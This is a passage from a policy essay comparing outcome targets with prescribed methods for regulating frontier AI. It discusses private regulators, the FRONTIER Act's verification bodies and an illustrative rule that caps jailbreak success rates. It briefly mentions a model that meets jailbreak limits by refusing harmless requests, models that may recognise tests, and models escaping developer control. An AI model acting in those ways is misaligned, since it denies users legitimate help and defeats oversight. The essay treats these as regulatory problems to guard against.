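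The nearest existing example is FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under the SEC's supervision. But FINRA has no competitors, and the SEC approves its rules instead of judging FINRA by outcomes. Hadfield wants private regulators to compete because competition should attract investment in better tests, including AI tools for overseeing AI.

Private regulators could also compete by being lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat did. Hadfield replies that a regulator would lose all its customers if it lost its licence, and that public agencies are prone to capture too. This is persuasive only if the government can tell when a private regulator has failed, and Hadfield accepts that the scheme depends on the government's ability to supervise them.

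*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. Developers could opt in to certification by one of several government-authorised private bodies. In return, they would be protected from lawsuits for damages when customers misuse their models. The certificate would confirm that the company had met a "heightened standard of care", which is closer to a judgement of its practices than to a measured outcome.

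Dean Ball's incentive would make it harder to hold companies responsible for results. A lawsuit makes a company pay when harm happens, however good its paperwork was. Under Ball's plan, the victim of a fraud committed with a certified company's model would lose a possible claim against the developer, so a lax certifier would leave the public with neither good oversight nor compensation. The plan includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom" and authorises several certifying bodies so that different approaches can be tried and compared.

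### What Microsoft asked for in Europe

Companies have also argued for rules that focus on outcomes. In a February 2025 paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft asked for "more outcome-oriented and less prescriptive Measures" in the EU's Code of Practice. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to Germany's economics ministry, according to the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2024).

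Microsoft's best example was a draft measure asking companies to commit a specific percentage of their engineering hours. Microsoft objected that this would lock in current ways of assessing risk when companies should be inventing better ones, such as automated red-teaming. The objection seems right, because a company that automates its testing may need fewer hours.

Two months later, in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft asked for more freedom over methods and appealed repeatedly to "regulatory outcomes". But it also asked the drafters to remove near-miss reporting and make outside assessment optional, arguing that the AI Act covers only confirmed incidents and that there were few qualified assessors. Both points have some merit, but a regulator that lets companies choose their methods needs more information about results, and near misses provide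 some of the best information available on rare disasters.

### Results that arrive in time

The public cares more about harm than about paperwork, and some AI harms are common enough to regulate directly. Hadfield suggests requiring self-driving cars to have fewer accidents than human drivers, and limiting how often chatbots make things up. A regulator could measure either rate within months.

Biological attacks are different because targets for rare catastrophes have to be based on prediction. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) summarises a workshop where officials and researchers distinguished targets based on measurement, such as emissions from a smokestack, from those based on prediction, such as a computer simulation of a nuclear plant. When a target relies on prediction, the regulator has to decide which predictions to trust, and may end up prescribing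 how companies build their models, which brings back the rigidity the target was meant to avoid. One participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which companies interpret their own data in ways that make their plans look safe. The German banks' estimates of default were probably an example.

Hadfield argues that governments can judge performance even when they don't know the best way to achieve it. This holds for car crashes but not for her example of biological weapons. A private regulator would have to run something like the novice study and infer the risk of an attack from it. To check whether the regulator had met the government's target, an official would have to judge the study.

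Targets can go wrong even when regulators can measure them. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) describes an American rule requiring medicine containers that children can't open. Adults struggled to open them too, and many then left the bottles open, which made poisoning more likely. Regulators took years to write a standard that covered both children and adults. An AI company could similarly meet a limit on jailbreaks by making its model refuse harmless requests, such as help with chemistry homework.

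Good evidence supports the claim that fixed methods age quickly. Ball points out that many of the thresholds lawmakers had used to define frontier models would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which developers improved through extra training after the main run. Developers also adjust their models almost every week. Ball would therefore regulate companies instead of individual models.

But this is mainly an argument against prescribing methods. A company that only has to disclose its method can change it at any time and report the change. A numerical target can become outdated just as fast if it depends on a particular test. Scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, so any legal limit based on a test like that would have needed rewriting within a year.

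A target should also let regulators compare companies and let companies look for cheaper or better ways to reach it, though comparison requires a common test, which takes away some of the companies' freedom to choose their methods. When Coglianese and colleagues looked for systematic studies comparing performance standards with other kinds of rule, they found none, and the evidence on innovation was thin. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) still thought the case for such standards was largely theoretical. He didn't suggest abandoning them, but warned that they can work badly when regulators can't adequately define, measure or monitor performance.

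Outcome targets still have one advantage even for rare disasters. A legislature that sets a target has to say how much risk it would accept, even if nobody can yet measure the risk accurately. Some people at the workshop thought that detailed rules, by contrast, could be a "fig leaf", because nobody may know how much safety they provide.

### The FRONTIER Act's "acceptable levels"

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, tries to set an outcome target and leave the method to the company. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

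Suppose a model is likely to bring $20 billion of benefits a year and could cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. If officials simply compare expected values, the model is acceptable as long as the chance of disaster is below 0.2% a year, because 0.2% of $10 trillion is $20 billion. A model with a 0.1% chance passes and one with a 1% chance fails badly, but a few years without a disaster would hardly help officials tell them apart.

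A company could also pass by predicting larger benefits. If it forecast benefits of $200 billion a year, the acceptable chance of disaster would rise to 2%. Some people would accept ten times the risk from a model that was ten times as useful, but others would object that the people who benefit may not be the ones who die.

The bill gives the job of assessing all this to independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A developer would have to hire one if, over three years, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieved acceptable levels. This goes well beyond the bill's annual compliance audit, which checks whether a company followed its own framework.

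To get a licence, an IVO must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methodologies it plans to use, explain how it will keep them up to date, and describe its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary has to find that "every element" of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assesses reach acceptable levels. An official therefore has to judge the IVO's methods before the IVO has assessed any models.

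Later checks on an IVO's work also depend on testing methods. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified are later found not to have achieved acceptable levels, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. A catastrophe might reveal such a failure, though one could also happen with a fairly safe model. Without a catastrophe, the Under Secretary would need a second assessment and a reason to trust it more than the first. The bill lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments, for instance to reproduce an IVO's findings or after a critical safety incident. These incidents include the theft of model weights and loss of control, even if no one is injured.

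The outcome standard gives assessors a question to answer, but how well they answer it depends on their methods. This is still an improvement on the Illinois audit, which mainly checks compliance.

The bill has weaknesses that disclosure wouldn't fix. Developers would choose their own IVOs, much as companies choose their auditors in Illinois. An IVO would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Perhaps nobody would take the job without some immunity, but it removes the most direct financial penalty for approving a dangerous model. The main penalty left would be losing its licence.

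If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan puts the maximum fine for violating such an order at $10 million per violation per day. In exchange for these federal powers, the bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk, so states could do little to compensate if the IVOs proved lenient.

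An OpenAI executive has endorsed the plan for outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But Congress may be slow to act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

### A combined rule for one hazard

A regulator can set a target and also regulate the method. Coglianese and colleagues give the example of American passenger trains, whose cars must have a particular crash-absorbing design and also absorb a set amount of the impact in crash tests.

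The following illustrative rule uses invented numbers. It addresses the hazard that someone gets past a released model's safeguards and obtains detailed help with a biological weapon.

1. Before testing, the company tells the regulator which version of the model it will test, what kinds of attack it will use and how many, and how often its grader makes mistakes. It must report every run.
2. The company reports the result with its uncertainty. If 2 of 1,500 attacks succeed, the measured rate is 0.13%, and the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 0.42%.
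3. The regulator has already set a threshold, which is that the upper limit must be below 0.5%.
4. If anyone finds a new way to get this kind of help from the released model, the company must report it within 72 hours and repeat the test with the new attack within 30 days, even if nobody has been hurt.
5. If the model fails at any point, the company can offer it only to vetted users until it passes.

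Each part prevents a different failure.

| Part removed | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Declared method | The company runs the whole test ten times and reports the best result. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would pass a single test about 2% of the time, but would pass at least one of ten about 18% of the time. |
| Result | The company describes a thorough test, and nobody outside learns that 200 attacks succeeded. |
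| Uncertainty | A rival whose model resisted 100 attacks reports a rate of 0% and looks safer, although its upper limit is about 3%. |
| Threshold set in advance | A company whose upper limit is 0.8% decides that 1% was acceptable all along. |
| Re-test after an incident | Someone publishes a new jailbreak a week after release, and the old passing result stands until the next model. |
| Consequence | The company reports that its model failed and keeps selling it to everyone. |

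The limit is the hardest part to defend. If people made 10,000 serious attempts a year to get this kind of help, a model at the 0.42% limit would provide it in 42 of them, and nobody knows how many of those would lead to an attack. Elected officials should probably set the limit, since it depends partly on how much risk the public will accept, and they should expect to change it.

The rule also needs protection against mistakes in the test. The company could predict how often such attempts will succeed in real use, and the regulator could check the prediction against a sample of conversations, as bank supervisors check predicted trading losses against actual ones. A minimum standard for safeguards could apply whatever the test found, like a capital floor for banks. A second limit, on how often the model refuses harmless biology questions, would discourage safeguards that block legitimate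 users, like a medicine bottle that adults can't open.

This rule works in theory because testers can make thousands of attempts and count the successes. A similar rule for a model escaping its developer's control would be much harder to write, since there is no agreed list of ways to escape and the model may recognise the test. For that hazard, the third step might have to be a written judgement by an independent evaluator, who would state in advance what evidence would change it.
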